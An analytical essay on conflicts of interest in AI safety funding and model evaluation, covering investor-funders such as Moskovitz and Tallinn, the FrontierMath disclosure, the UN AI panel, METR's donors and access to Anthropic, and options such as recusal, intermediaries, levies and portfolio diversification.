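The financial tie through Moskovitz has also changed, as he and Cari Tuna reportedly moved their Anthropic stake, then worth about $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. If so, they no longer get richer when Anthropic's value rises, but their philanthropy has more to give away. This institutional interest matters most when Coefficient decides whether to fund groups that grade developers' safety practices or campaign for rules that Anthropic opposes. There is no public evidence that it has refused a project in order to protect Anthropic, but outsiders could rarely recognise such a refusal.

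Tallinn's conflict is more direct, because he invested in Anthropic and is paying for more than half of SFF's 2026 main round. He has influence in the S-process even when he chooses no projects, because he decides how much to trust each evaluator. He has defended his AI investments as a way to influence how companies handle safety and to displace less careful investors. In 2023 he praised Anthropic's focus on safety but said he wasn't sure that it, or anyone, should be building such systems.

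Tallinn's grants provide some evidence about how he handles the conflict. In 2025, SFF recommended about $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. A halt would probably destroy much of the value of Anthropic's shares, so someone using philanthropy to protect that investment would be unlikely to fund this work. The grant doesn't rule out a subtler effect, such as Tallinn weighing criticism of Anthropic differently from criticism of its rivals.

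### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released a set of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, when earlier models had solved no more than 2%. Epoch didn't reveal that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark until around that date, in a revised version of its paper. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems for it hadn't known about the funding.

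OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. After criticism online in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He admitted Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set to check results.

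Both organisations had an interest in the outcome, because OpenAI wanted an impressive score and Epoch depended on OpenAI for part of its income. Neither fact shows that the score was false. But readers who thought an independent group had set the test had no reason to ask the most important question, which was whether OpenAI had seen the answers. Some of the mathematicians might also have refused to write problems had they known the work was for a developer.

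In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%. OpenAI had used a different version of the model, more computing power and a different set of problems, so the gap between the two scores doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems. If anything, the result counts in Epoch's favour, because it published a figure that was awkward for a company that had paid it. Epoch has since received a large grant from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors backed OpenAI's rival, so its potential conflicts of interest could now favour either company.

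### An adviser whose organisation won a grant

The Alignment Project has an institutional conflict, or at least the conditions for one, because one of its first grantees is LawZero, where its adviser Yoshua Bengio is co-president, according to the UN's *Panel Members*. UK AISI says the advisers' role is to "guide the direction and research focus" of the project.

Under the published rules, the advisers have no part in choosing grants. UK AISI also told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards. Neither the list of advisers nor the rules show that Bengio took part in the decision on LawZero. The application guidance doesn't name the people who took part, so outsiders can't check whether anyone stepped aside.

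Advisers without a vote can still affect who wins if they help choose a fund's research questions. One of the project's two main questions is how to design AI systems that don't attempt dangerous actions. That closely describes the research at LawZero, which trains the component that checks hypotheses to have as little agency as possible. Bengio's advice may have shaped the call, or he and AISI's staff may have separately reached the same view of what matters. The match is also a good reason to fund LawZero, and reviewers with no connection to Bengio might well have chosen it.

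*One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) examines how this role combines with others. The British government commissioned Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on advanced AI. In April 2025 it gave notice of a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded. The first reason it gave was his "unique relationship" with the project as the report's chair. That is understandable if the contract supported his work as chair, because no other institute could offer him. Kahl objects that each role may be properly governed without any evidence that someone checks how the roles combine.

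Other advisers also have ties. The list includes the head of Redwood Research and a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. It describes Zico Kolter as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, but he also joined OpenAI's board in 2024, well before OpenAI gave the project £5.6 million. An applicant who relied on the list would miss his board seat, although the seat is public knowledge and a short introduction to an adviser isn't a register of interests.

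### The UN's scientific panel

Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's 40 members assess evidence on AI for governments, so their judgements can affect the rules for AI companies.

SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*, a report from the Slovak news agency, noted in February 2026 that the nominees to a UN panel included Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. António Guterres, the UN's secretary-general, said that all members would serve in a personal capacity, independently of any government, company or institution. An employer therefore can't instruct a member how to vote, but the member still depends on the employer for a salary and a career.

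Governments can create the same difficulty. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, Ukraine's representative abstained and objected to the Russian nominee. He said the nominee had close links to Russian state institutions, including a role in managing a leading state-owned bank, and called this a potential conflict of interest. That description is fair if the facts are right.

*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in September that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response, but acknowledging a conflict does not mean admitting that the panel changed a finding to please anyone. A tie to an investor is also less direct than a job at the company, because any influence has to pass through the investor. Since Tallinn, Moskovitz and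 other early investors in AI companies also fund so much safety research, a panel that excluded everyone with such a tie would lose many of the field's specialists.

Disclosure would let readers judge how much each tie matters. The UN General Assembly required candidates for its Scientific Panel on AI to declare their interests, but Tucker, Dignum and colleagues found no individual declarations in the panel's first report in July (*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, 2026). The report listed its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much each gave or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues stressed that these omissions were not evidence of capture. They also noted that the panel warned about developers assessing their own systems, yet relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. Replacing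 every member who has a company tie would not end that reliance.

A member's ties reveal little about why they hold a particular opinion. For example, The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* quotes Barral as saying at an event in New York on 21 September that "investing in fear is not that helpful". As a Google DeepMind executive, she has an obvious interest in calming the public, but Ressa, an investigative reporter, and Bengio, who has spent years warning about the dangers of AI, made similar points there. Barral's employer may have influenced her view, or she may hold it for the same reasons they do.

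The panel began with few agreed procedures for handling such cases. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the founding resolution did not specify how the panel would set its own rules. In the UN's scientific bodies on climate change and biodiversity, an assembly of all member states sets the rules, including the policy on conflicts of interest. This makes the procedure clear, but it puts governments, which have their own interests, in charge of it.

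## Rules for limiting conflicts of interest

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, takes no money from the companies it assesses but can't do most of its work without their cooperation. It is therefore a good test case for what conflict-of-interest rules can achieve. Salaries, shareholdings, friendships and the fear of losing access can all bias a judgement, and a rule usually addresses only some of these. The table lists the rules from weakest to strongest.

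| Rule | What it closes | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Secrecy | The interest itself | Some privacy |
| Recusal | A conflicted person's vote | Informal influence, and interests that the whole organisation shares | Scarce expertise |
| Refusal of certain gifts | Dependence on those donors' money | Dependence on access, and other donors' shares | The money |
| Disposal of shares | Gains from a rising share price | Loyalty, friendship and belief | Future growth in the shares |
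| Intermediary | The payer's choice of researcher and control of results | The payer's freedom to stop paying | Overheads and delay |
| Compulsory contributions | The payer's freedom to stop paying | Lobbying over rates and definitions | A law and a body to enforce it |

### Disclosure and recusal

Disclosure helps readers know which kind of error to look for. It also helps contributors decide whether to take part, as the mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath could have done if they had known about OpenAI's funding. But readers still have to judge how much to discount a conflicted source's claims, and they do this badly.

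Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest can make people's judgments less accurate. Volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had a better view of it. Advisers who earned more for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more for high guesses suggested about $20 when the guessers didn't know about this incentive and about $24 when they did. Guessers who knew about the incentive discounted the advice, but not by enough, so their errors grew. Disclosure may have made the advisers feel free to exaggerate.

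Disclosing a conflict of interest can raise trust in a biased adviser. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sunita Sah, Prashant Malaviya and Debora Thompson, 2018) found that people who read a blogger's disclosure quickly tended to trust the blogger more, apparently because they took the conflict as a sign of expertise. People who thought about the disclosure carefully trusted the blogger less.

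METR's disclosures are unusually frank. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR wrote that its work with unreleased models and the free computing it receives give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. It also disclosed that it works in a research centre that hosts some of the companies' staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, but still praises this candour. The candour is a good reason to believe METR's account of its conflicts, but it doesn't show that the conflicts had no effect on its findings.

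Disclosing a conflict of interest achieves more when someone has to act on the disclosure. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) requires staff to avoid or mitigate real or perceived financial conflicts, so a professor's declaration can change who runs a study. When a conflict is disclosed in a METR report, by contrast, readers can only decide whether to believe the report.

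Recusal removes a conflicted person from a decision. NPR reports that METR's conflict policy weighs "required skills and potential bias" rather than barring everyone with a close friend at Anthropic from its Anthropic assessments, so some people with ties may still take part. Gyges points out that accountants face a stricter standard, since an auditor who had lived with or dated a client would normally count as conflicted.

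AI evaluation has far fewer qualified people than accountancy, so recusals are more likely to leave too few reviewers. Suppose a review needs three people, and each qualified person has an independent 50% chance of having a tie. A pool of eight will include enough reviewers without ties 86% of the time, but a pool of four will only 31% of the time. Recusal also can't remove an interest that everyone at METR shares, such as keeping access to the models.

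### What METR accepts and refuses

METR publishes a partial list of its supporters, which includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Astralis Foundation, pooled funds at Longview Philanthropy, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR has also received grants that SFF recommended and money from UK AISI, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

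METR's *Why donate?* rules out donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and its *Featured Research* says it takes no compensation for risk assessments. METR does accept access to models and large numbers of free tokens, the units companies use to measure model usage. It has not put a value on the tokens.

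METR has raised large sums while refusing company money. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. This was more than four times the roughly $17 million described in METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), which was its first funding on an institutional scale. The 2026 notice doesn't name the donors or say how many years the money covers.

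Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues instead that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they would be in an established industry. Fees would make evaluators less dependent on a few philanthropists, but an evaluator that depends on fees has a reason to please its clients. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the example of Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

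METR's policy avoids that danger. Few evaluators could copy it without comparable donors, and it makes the donors' own interests more important.

### Access that money cannot buy

METR still depends on companies for most of its risk assessments. It lists 22, from GPT-4 and Claude in 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and marks 19 as partnerships with companies. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, which anyone can download.

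METR could probably pay for many of its tokens out of $71 million, but only Anthropic can provide its unreleased models or the records of how it monitors its own agents. If METR upset the company and lost this access, no donor could replace it. Refusing Anthropic's money therefore prevents the company from threatening to withhold funding, but not from making the more serious threat to withhold access.

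Companies already use their control of access to set the terms of outside evaluations. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five working days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release, but it received four. SecureBio had already reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days. A policy specialist at Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

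Contracts or laws could fix a short deadline, but donors' money can't. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. They propose a common classification of access, which would let contracts or regulators require something more definite. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that are hard to deceive. It also notes that even the best current assessments use much less of companies' private information than audits in established industries do.

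Anthropic has since given METR much better terms. On 15 October 2026, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees had received Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Their access is broadly comparable to what Anthropic's risk assessment teams have. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic can ask it to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and certain details of model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR can also explain the removals publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified.

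These terms make it much harder for Anthropic to suppress a finding. SecureBio, by contrast, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of evaluators and needs the company's permission to publish. Even under METR's terms, Anthropic can decide whether to continue the arrangement, and six people who share an office with Anthropic's staff will probably grow closer to them. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors inside large banks, but a bank can't choose to end its supervision.

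Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more cautious about talking to evaluators.

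In March 2026, METR published new weaknesses it had found in Anthropic's internal monitoring of agents, and in October it did the same for OpenAI. This is evidence that METR does not hide every problem, but weaker evidence about how it would handle a finding that could stop a profitable release, because companies benefit from learning about weaknesses they can fix.

### The dispute over METR's donors

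On 14 September 2026, two days after Anthropic's chief executive proposed outside evaluators such as METR for his company, Bass (2026) alleged on X that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". He argued that Dustin Moskovitz put Anthropic shares into the Good Ventures Foundation, that this foundation funds most of the groups around METR, and that METR therefore can't risk harming Anthropic. The post had nearly 5 million views when Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* covered it without assessing whether it was true.

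| Bass's claim | What public evidence shows |
|---|---|
| METR is on Anthropic's payroll | METR says it has taken no AI company money, but it accepts free tokens and access |
| The foundation's Anthropic shares are worth more than $7.7bn | Forbes put the donated stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which gives about $7.7bn as an upper limit at the $965bn valuation of May 2026 |
| The shares make up most of the foundation's portfolio | Its latest available filing shows $10.1bn in assets and doesn't list Anthropic by name |
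| METR depends on this money through its donors | METR's incomplete donor list names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving |

Public evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic shares make up most of the foundation's portfolio, as Bass claims. The calculation here assumes that the $10.1 billion included the stake at $500 million, its estimated value in 2025, and that nothing else in the portfolio changed. If the stake rose to $7.7 billion, it would then make up about 45% of the total, slightly less than a majority. At Anthropic's later listing value of $1.5 trillion, a 0.8% stake would be worth $12 billion and make up about 56%. It also isn't certain that this foundation holds the shares. Moskovitz said that they are "entirely in our foundation", but Forbes reported only that they were in an unnamed nonprofit vehicle. Coefficient Giving's chief executive said that the shares did not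 go to Coefficient.

METR's conflict policy, as quoted by Protos, says that METR has never received payment for assessments that identify a company and that it seeks broad and independent funding. This answers the claim about a payroll but not the one about the donors' shares.

Bass's broader point is partly right, though METR's own list of funders supports it for a different reason. METR thanks Schmidt Sciences and SFF, whose donors include early investors in Anthropic. Some of METR's money therefore comes from people who have profited, or could profit, from Anthropic's growth. The public record doesn't show how much of the $71 million they supplied.

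The shares give a donor a much stronger financial incentive than they give METR. If a damaging report cut Anthropic's share price by 1%, a foundation with $7.7 billion in shares would lose $77 million, more than all of METR's recent commitments. If METR could expect to receive 0.5% of that foundation's wealth, it would lose only $385,000. The serious danger is that a donor might stop giving after a critical report, or that METR's leaders might soften a report for fear of losing the donor. Bass presents no evidence that either has happened.

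Bass also argues that the same donors pay for alarming journalism about AI, which creates demand for evaluators. Protos found that Coefficient had made two awards totalling $3.7 million to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025 but says that donors don't control its reporting. These facts establish a large common funder but fall far short of showing a coordinated campaign.

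METR could settle much of the dispute by publishing what percentage of its income comes from each large donor and whether that donor owns shares in a company METR tests. Its ban on gifts from company employees doesn't cover investors, whose stakes can be far larger than a typical employee's.

### The evaluators' letter

In November 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on how embedded evaluators should work. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. One of the letter's conditions is that companies should rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent".

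Anthropic's choice of its first embedded evaluator shows why such a condition matters. In September it chose Accenture, a consulting firm that also has a business arrangement with Anthropic to promote its tools to other companies. NPR found that the press releases did not mention this potential conflict. An evaluator in Accenture's position could lose business by embarrassing Anthropic, much as Arthur Andersen could have lost its consulting fees.

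*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) applies the condition to the Forum's own members. It describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and give to charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move between all three. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight previously worked at OpenAI, at a Georgetown University centre funded by the same charitable movement, and at Longview Philanthropy. A METR board member was once a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator.

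Bak-Coleman judges these ties by METR's own test of whether an outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. He asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with oil or tobacco companies instead of AI companies, and expects that few would call it independent.

His argument about public trust is strong because embedded evaluators have no legal powers, so a critical report can change a company's behaviour only if customers, investors or governments believe it. The map is weaker evidence of bias because it counts both a past job at OpenAI and a current salary from it as ties. The comparison with tobacco also leaves out grants that go against a donor's own investments, such as Jaan Tallinn's support for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

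According to Bak-Coleman, the letter's model comes from the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. They work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which moves them to another site after a limited number of years and recovers most of its budget through compulsory fees on the industry. The plants pay for inspection but can't choose the inspector or end the visit, whereas AI companies can currently do both. A voluntary standard could include at least the rotation, and also require evaluators to wait a year or two before joining a company they had assessed.

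### Refusing gifts and giving away shares

To limit conflicts of interest, Astralis, one of METR's donors, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy. It pools gifts from more than a dozen donors, and Manifund reports that no single donor dominates.

This policy makes it hard for a company to threaten Astralis's income, and it lets an evaluator take money from Astralis with fairly little conflict of interest. However, it doesn't seem to exclude people who own shares in an AI company but don't work there. It also can't prevent conflicts that come from friendships or intellectual commitments, and people could disagree about which companies count as "major".

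The policy will rule out more donations as AI wealth grows. Anthropic's seven co-founders alone have pledged shares worth $112 billion at the listing price, and Astralis couldn't accept any of this money while they worked at Anthropic. If every safety funder had the same rule, that wealth would go to other causes or to the donors' own foundations. A mix of policies may therefore serve the field better, with the strictest rules for groups that grade companies and looser ones for work such as mathematical theory.

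Coefficient Giving faces a different problem because it now invests in AI and biosecurity companies. On 22 October 2026, it announced that it and Good Ventures will by default donate their equity in these companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. The aim is to fund AI policy work without a financial interest in the companies that policy would affect. According to Manifund, the foundation reports that Coefficient estimates such investments will total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

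Giving the shares away immediately removes the most direct conflict, but Coefficient can still keep some financial interest in them if it cuts its own grants in response. If the charity receives equity worth $100 million and Coefficient then cuts its planned malaria grants by $60 million, Coefficient has $60 million more for other causes, so it would still benefit from a higher share price. The rule works best if Coefficient decides its other malaria grants without regard to the equity.

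Coefficient will also want its investments to succeed, because its reputation depends partly on choosing companies well. The words "by default" allow exceptions. The rule, as Manifund describes it, applies to companies in which Coefficient and Good Ventures invest, so it may not cover Moskovitz's Anthropic stake, which he acquired as a private investor and which is at the centre of the dispute over METR.

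Selling the Anthropic stake would close that gap, but a sale at $500 million in 2025 would have given up as much as $7.2 billion in growth by the following May. Supporters of a sale have to argue either that greater trust in the research is worth that much to the field or that nobody could have counted on the growth.

A funder could adopt both policies, since Astralis limits who can influence it through gifts, while Coefficient limits what it can gain from its own investments.

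### Putting someone between payer and researcher

An intermediary lets companies pay for audits without choosing their auditors. The best direct evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to hire and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 factories. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a central pool, and had others repeat some of their measurements.

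Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then cut their emissions. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Factory emissions are also easier to remeasure than a model's tendency to deceive. But AI funders could copy all three changes, including the repeat tests.

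Some intermediaries provide less distance. For instance, Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project, but OpenAI still decides whether to give again.

The Health Effects Institute has a much stronger structure. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the vehicle industry created it in 1980 to study the health effects of air pollution, and each side has typically paid about half of its core budget. Carmakers had good reason to take part because they needed research that the EPA would accept. A 1977 law barred them from using emission controls that created an unreasonable risk to health.

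Neither sponsor runs the institute, which has an independent board and two scientific committees. The Research Committee selects and oversees studies. The Review Committee has no part in selecting them and publishes its own commentary alongside each finished report, so the people who chose a project don't also judge it. The institute publishes results whichever sponsor they favour and takes no position on what the rules should be.

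The Health Effects Institute faced its best-known test in the late 1990s, when industry groups and some members of Congress disputed two studies linking fine particles to early deaths. One, by Harvard researchers, had found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted of six cities than in the least polluted. The institute gave the original data to a new team, which reported a difference of 28% in 2000. This result supported stricter pollution rules, even though carmakers had helped pay for the work.

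The institute has also published results that suited industry, including a study in which exhaust from modern diesel engines did not cause lung cancer in rats. After researchers found a problem with the software settings in its large study of American cities, it published a new analysis in 2003 that lowered the estimated rise in daily deaths for a given increase in particles from 0.41% to 0.27%. These cases show that the institute could publish findings that either side disliked, though they don't prove that sponsors never influenced the choice of topics.

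An institute for AI safety research would need guaranteed access to unreleased models and private records, which doesn't yet exist. Air pollution researchers, by contrast, can buy a car or measure the air in a city without a carmaker's permission. An AI institute would also have to work faster, because the reanalysis of the pollution studies took about three years and a developer may release several models in that time.

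The EPA and the carmakers also had different interests, which helped each side check the other. That balance would be weaker in an American AI institute if the government mainly wanted the industry to grow. CNBC reports that President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing". Joint funding from several governments, or a share for consumer groups and insurers, could restore some of the difference in interests.

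Companies would also need a reason to pay. Koivula and Tlaie describe how, after a fatal explosion in 1865, more than 20 German entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies. Because the association insured the boilers, its members shared a financial interest in honest inspections. AI companies have no comparable mutual insurance, so a law would probably have to give them a reason to pay.

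### Levies and fixed shares for safety

Compulsory contributions could be a levy that companies pay to an outside body, or a requirement that they spend a fixed share of their research budgets on safety. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

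| Task | Levy | Fixed share of a company's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the money | A tax authority or regulator | Nobody, since the company keeps and spends it |
| Defining safety research | The body that awards the grants | A regulator, for every project at every company |
| Allocating the money | Independent committees | The company |
| Auditing | Checks on revenue, which companies already report | Checks on how companies label their work |

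A fixed share could direct far more money to safety research. A company that now spends $500 million of its $9 billion research budget on safety would have to spend $3 billion, which is more than all the private funders in Manifund's bulletin expect to give in 2026. The company's researchers would also have the models and computing power they need.

But the company could meet much of the target by relabeling existing work. If it already spends $2.5 billion on making its chatbots follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, it could call that safety research. The label would be hard to prove wrong. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, improves both safety and the product. An auditor would have to decide such cases project by project, often using confidential evidence.

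Requiring companies to spend a fixed share of their resources on safety research does nothing to reduce conflicts of interest, because the company still chooses the questions and controls publication. A promised share is also hard to enforce from outside. OpenAI, for example, pledged a fifth of its computing power to an alignment team that it later disbanded. A sensible first step would be to make companies publish their safety spending under a common definition. Regulators could then see how much other work is relabelled as safety before they make a minimum share a legal duty.

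A levy would raise less, but the companies wouldn't choose who receives the money. In April 2025, Britain replaced voluntary donations from gambling businesses with a levy of 0.1% to 1.1% of what they keep from customers' bets. The government expected it to raise about £100 million a year. The Gambling Commission collects the money, and a fifth goes to research through UK Research and Innovation, which is also a partner in the Alignment Project.

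A 0.1% levy on AI companies with combined annual revenue of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year. The collector would only have to check revenue, so companies couldn't reduce their bill by relabelling research. Charging the levy on sales within a country would stop developers from avoiding it by moving their headquarters. An institute with separate research and review committees could award the grants, and a national audit office could check its accounts.

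Companies would still have ways to influence a levy. American drug makers pay compulsory fees that cover a large part of the cost of reviewing new medicines, but Congress renews the fees every five years after the regulator negotiates with the industry. An AI levy would be harder for companies to influence if its rate were permanent or changed by a fixed formula. The government would also gain influence by choosing committee members, which matters because governments buy AI systems and want their own companies to succeed.

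Developers might also respond to a levy by cutting their voluntary support, which would shrink the levy's benefit. If a $100 million levy led them to cut $60 million from their grants and free computing, outside research would gain only $40 million. The levy money would at least be more independent than the support it replaced. But it would not give researchers the right to examine unreleased models, so the law creating the levy would also have to specify who gets access, for how long, and who can publish the results.

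## Dividing money among research approaches

Whether the money comes from a levy or a donor, somebody has to divide it among interpretability, evaluation, security and other approaches. A portfolio is the set of projects that a funder or field supports, judged together. Picking the best projects one by one can produce a poor portfolio, because the value of a project often depends on which others go ahead.

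Suppose a funder has $2 million and three projects each need $1 million. Two teams want to build similar detectors for deceptive models. Either detector alone would be worth 10 units of good, but both together would be worth only 12. A third team's work on protecting models from theft is worth 7. A funder that ranks the projects separately will fund both detectors, for a total of 12. One detector and the theft-protection project would be worth 17.

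Ranking projects separately can also undervalue those that depend on each other. A test for deception is of little use if nobody can correct the models that fail it, and a correction method is hard to trust without a test. If each project is worth 1 alone but the two are worth 20 together, a panel that scores them separately will probably reject both.

### Equal value at the margin

The basic rule is to move money between approaches until the last dollar does the same expected good in each. If the last dollar would do more good in security than in interpretability, moving a dollar from interpretability to security raises the total. SFF's evaluators apply the same idea to individual applicants when they draw marginal-value curves.

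Let Vᵢ(xᵢ) be the expected good from spending xᵢ on approach i. The funder wants to maximize the total expected good within a fixed budget. If returns fall as spending grows, the best division gives every funded approach the same marginal value, Vᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ. An approach whose first dollar would do less good than λ gets nothing.

How quickly returns fall as funding grows matters as much as the merits of the approaches. Suppose a funder with $100 million believes that approach A is three times as valuable as approach B at every level of funding. If quadrupling an approach's funding doubles the good it does, A should get $90 million and B $10 million. If each doubling of funding adds the same amount of good, A should get $75 million and B $25 million. If returns don't fall at all, A should get everything. Funders rarely know which of these cases is closest to their own, because they can seldom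 measure how much good earlier spending did.

Some approaches also need a minimum amount of money. If a laboratory needs $20 million of equipment before its first experiment, an extra $1 million achieves nothing. A funder that moves money in small steps will therefore never discover the laboratory's value. The funder has to compare what the full $20 million would achieve there with what it could achieve elsewhere.

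The rule is even harder to apply when there are other funders, because the value of the last dollar given to an approach depends on what everyone spends on it. Two funders may fill the same gap at once, or a grant may only replace money that another funder would have given.

Only the field's combined portfolio needs to be balanced, so a funder with 1% of the money can sensibly put all of it into one neglected approach. Coefficient Giving has less freedom to specialise because its choices largely determine that balance.

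### Approaches that fail together

If four approaches each have an independent 20% chance of producing a method that prevents a particular harm, the chance that all four fail is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 59%.

Now suppose all four rely on advanced models continuing to reason in text that people can read, and that this assumption has a 40% chance of being true. If it is true, each approach independently has a 50% chance of success. If it is false, they all fail. Each approach still has a 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% chance of success, but the chance that at least one works is only 0.4 × (1 − 0.5⁴) = 37.5%.

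A reviewer who scored the proposals one at a time would see no difference between these two sets. Adding more approaches of the same kind would barely help, since even ten of them would have just under a 40% chance of producing at least one success, compared with 89% for ten independent approaches.

| Set of four approaches | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| All independent, 20% each | 59% |
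| Two pairs, each with its own 40% assumption | 51% |
| Three that share an assumption, and an independent one with a 10% chance | 41.5% |
| All four share an assumption | 37.5% |

The third row shows that a funder can be right to replace a project with one that is half as likely to succeed. In this example, any independent approach with more than about a 4% chance of succeeding would be a better fourth choice than another approach that shares the assumption.

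The shared assumption is so harmful in this example because a second success adds nothing. If every success reduced risk by the same amount, the two sets would be equally good in expectation, since both average 0.8 successes. Real portfolios fall somewhere between these cases. Safeguards that back each other up are close to the case where one success is enough, so layers with the same weakness are worth much less than they seem.

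### Looking for shared assumptions

A funder can ask applicants to list what must be true for their work to prevent harm, including conditions outside the laboratory. It can then add up how much of its money depends on each condition. Here is a hypothetical $10 million portfolio.

| Project | Budget | Models reason in readable text | Developers give access | At least three years remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
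| Monitoring models' written reasoning | $4m | Needed | Needed | |
| Testing unreleased models | $3m | | Needed | |
| Mathematical theory of AI goals | $2m | | | Needed |
| Interpretability on open models | $1m | | | |
| Money that depends on the condition | | $4m | $7m | $2m |

Seventy percent of the money depends on developers' cooperation, so the four approaches are less independent than they look. The funder might accept that risk, move some of the money, or pay for legal work that would make access more secure.

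Applicants will probably overlook assumptions that everyone around them shares. The funder could ask a critic from another school of thought to fill in the same table independently, then compare the two versions. It could also suppose that each condition is false in turn and ask which projects would still be worth funding.

Technical projects can't hedge against every assumption, because nearly all of them depend on developers adopting what works. The main protection against developers not doing so is work on policy and standards. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* lists governance and policy work alongside technical research, training and projects meant for short timelines, which gives its AI fund some of this protection.

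### Long shots and worldviews

Hits-based giving is one of two influential funding models that Holden Karnofsky set out at Open Philanthropy in 2016. The funder accepts that most grants will fail, because a few great successes can make up for the failures. This works best when one success could be worth hundreds of ordinary grants and cautious funders have avoided such projects.

The usual danger is that the funder can't tell bad luck from bad judgement. If each of 20 grants has a 5% chance of a great success, there is a 36% chance that none succeeds. If each has only a 1% chance, the figure is 82%. Twenty failures are therefore weak evidence that the funder chose badly, and it could make poor grants for years before anyone could prove it.

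Coefficient Giving's current practices suit this model. It committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, so the grantmaker doesn't have to convince a committee to fund an unusual idea. But a large grant isn't necessarily speculative, and Redwood Research and Epoch AI had long track records before their latest awards. Resolution is a better example of a large bet on a new organisation.

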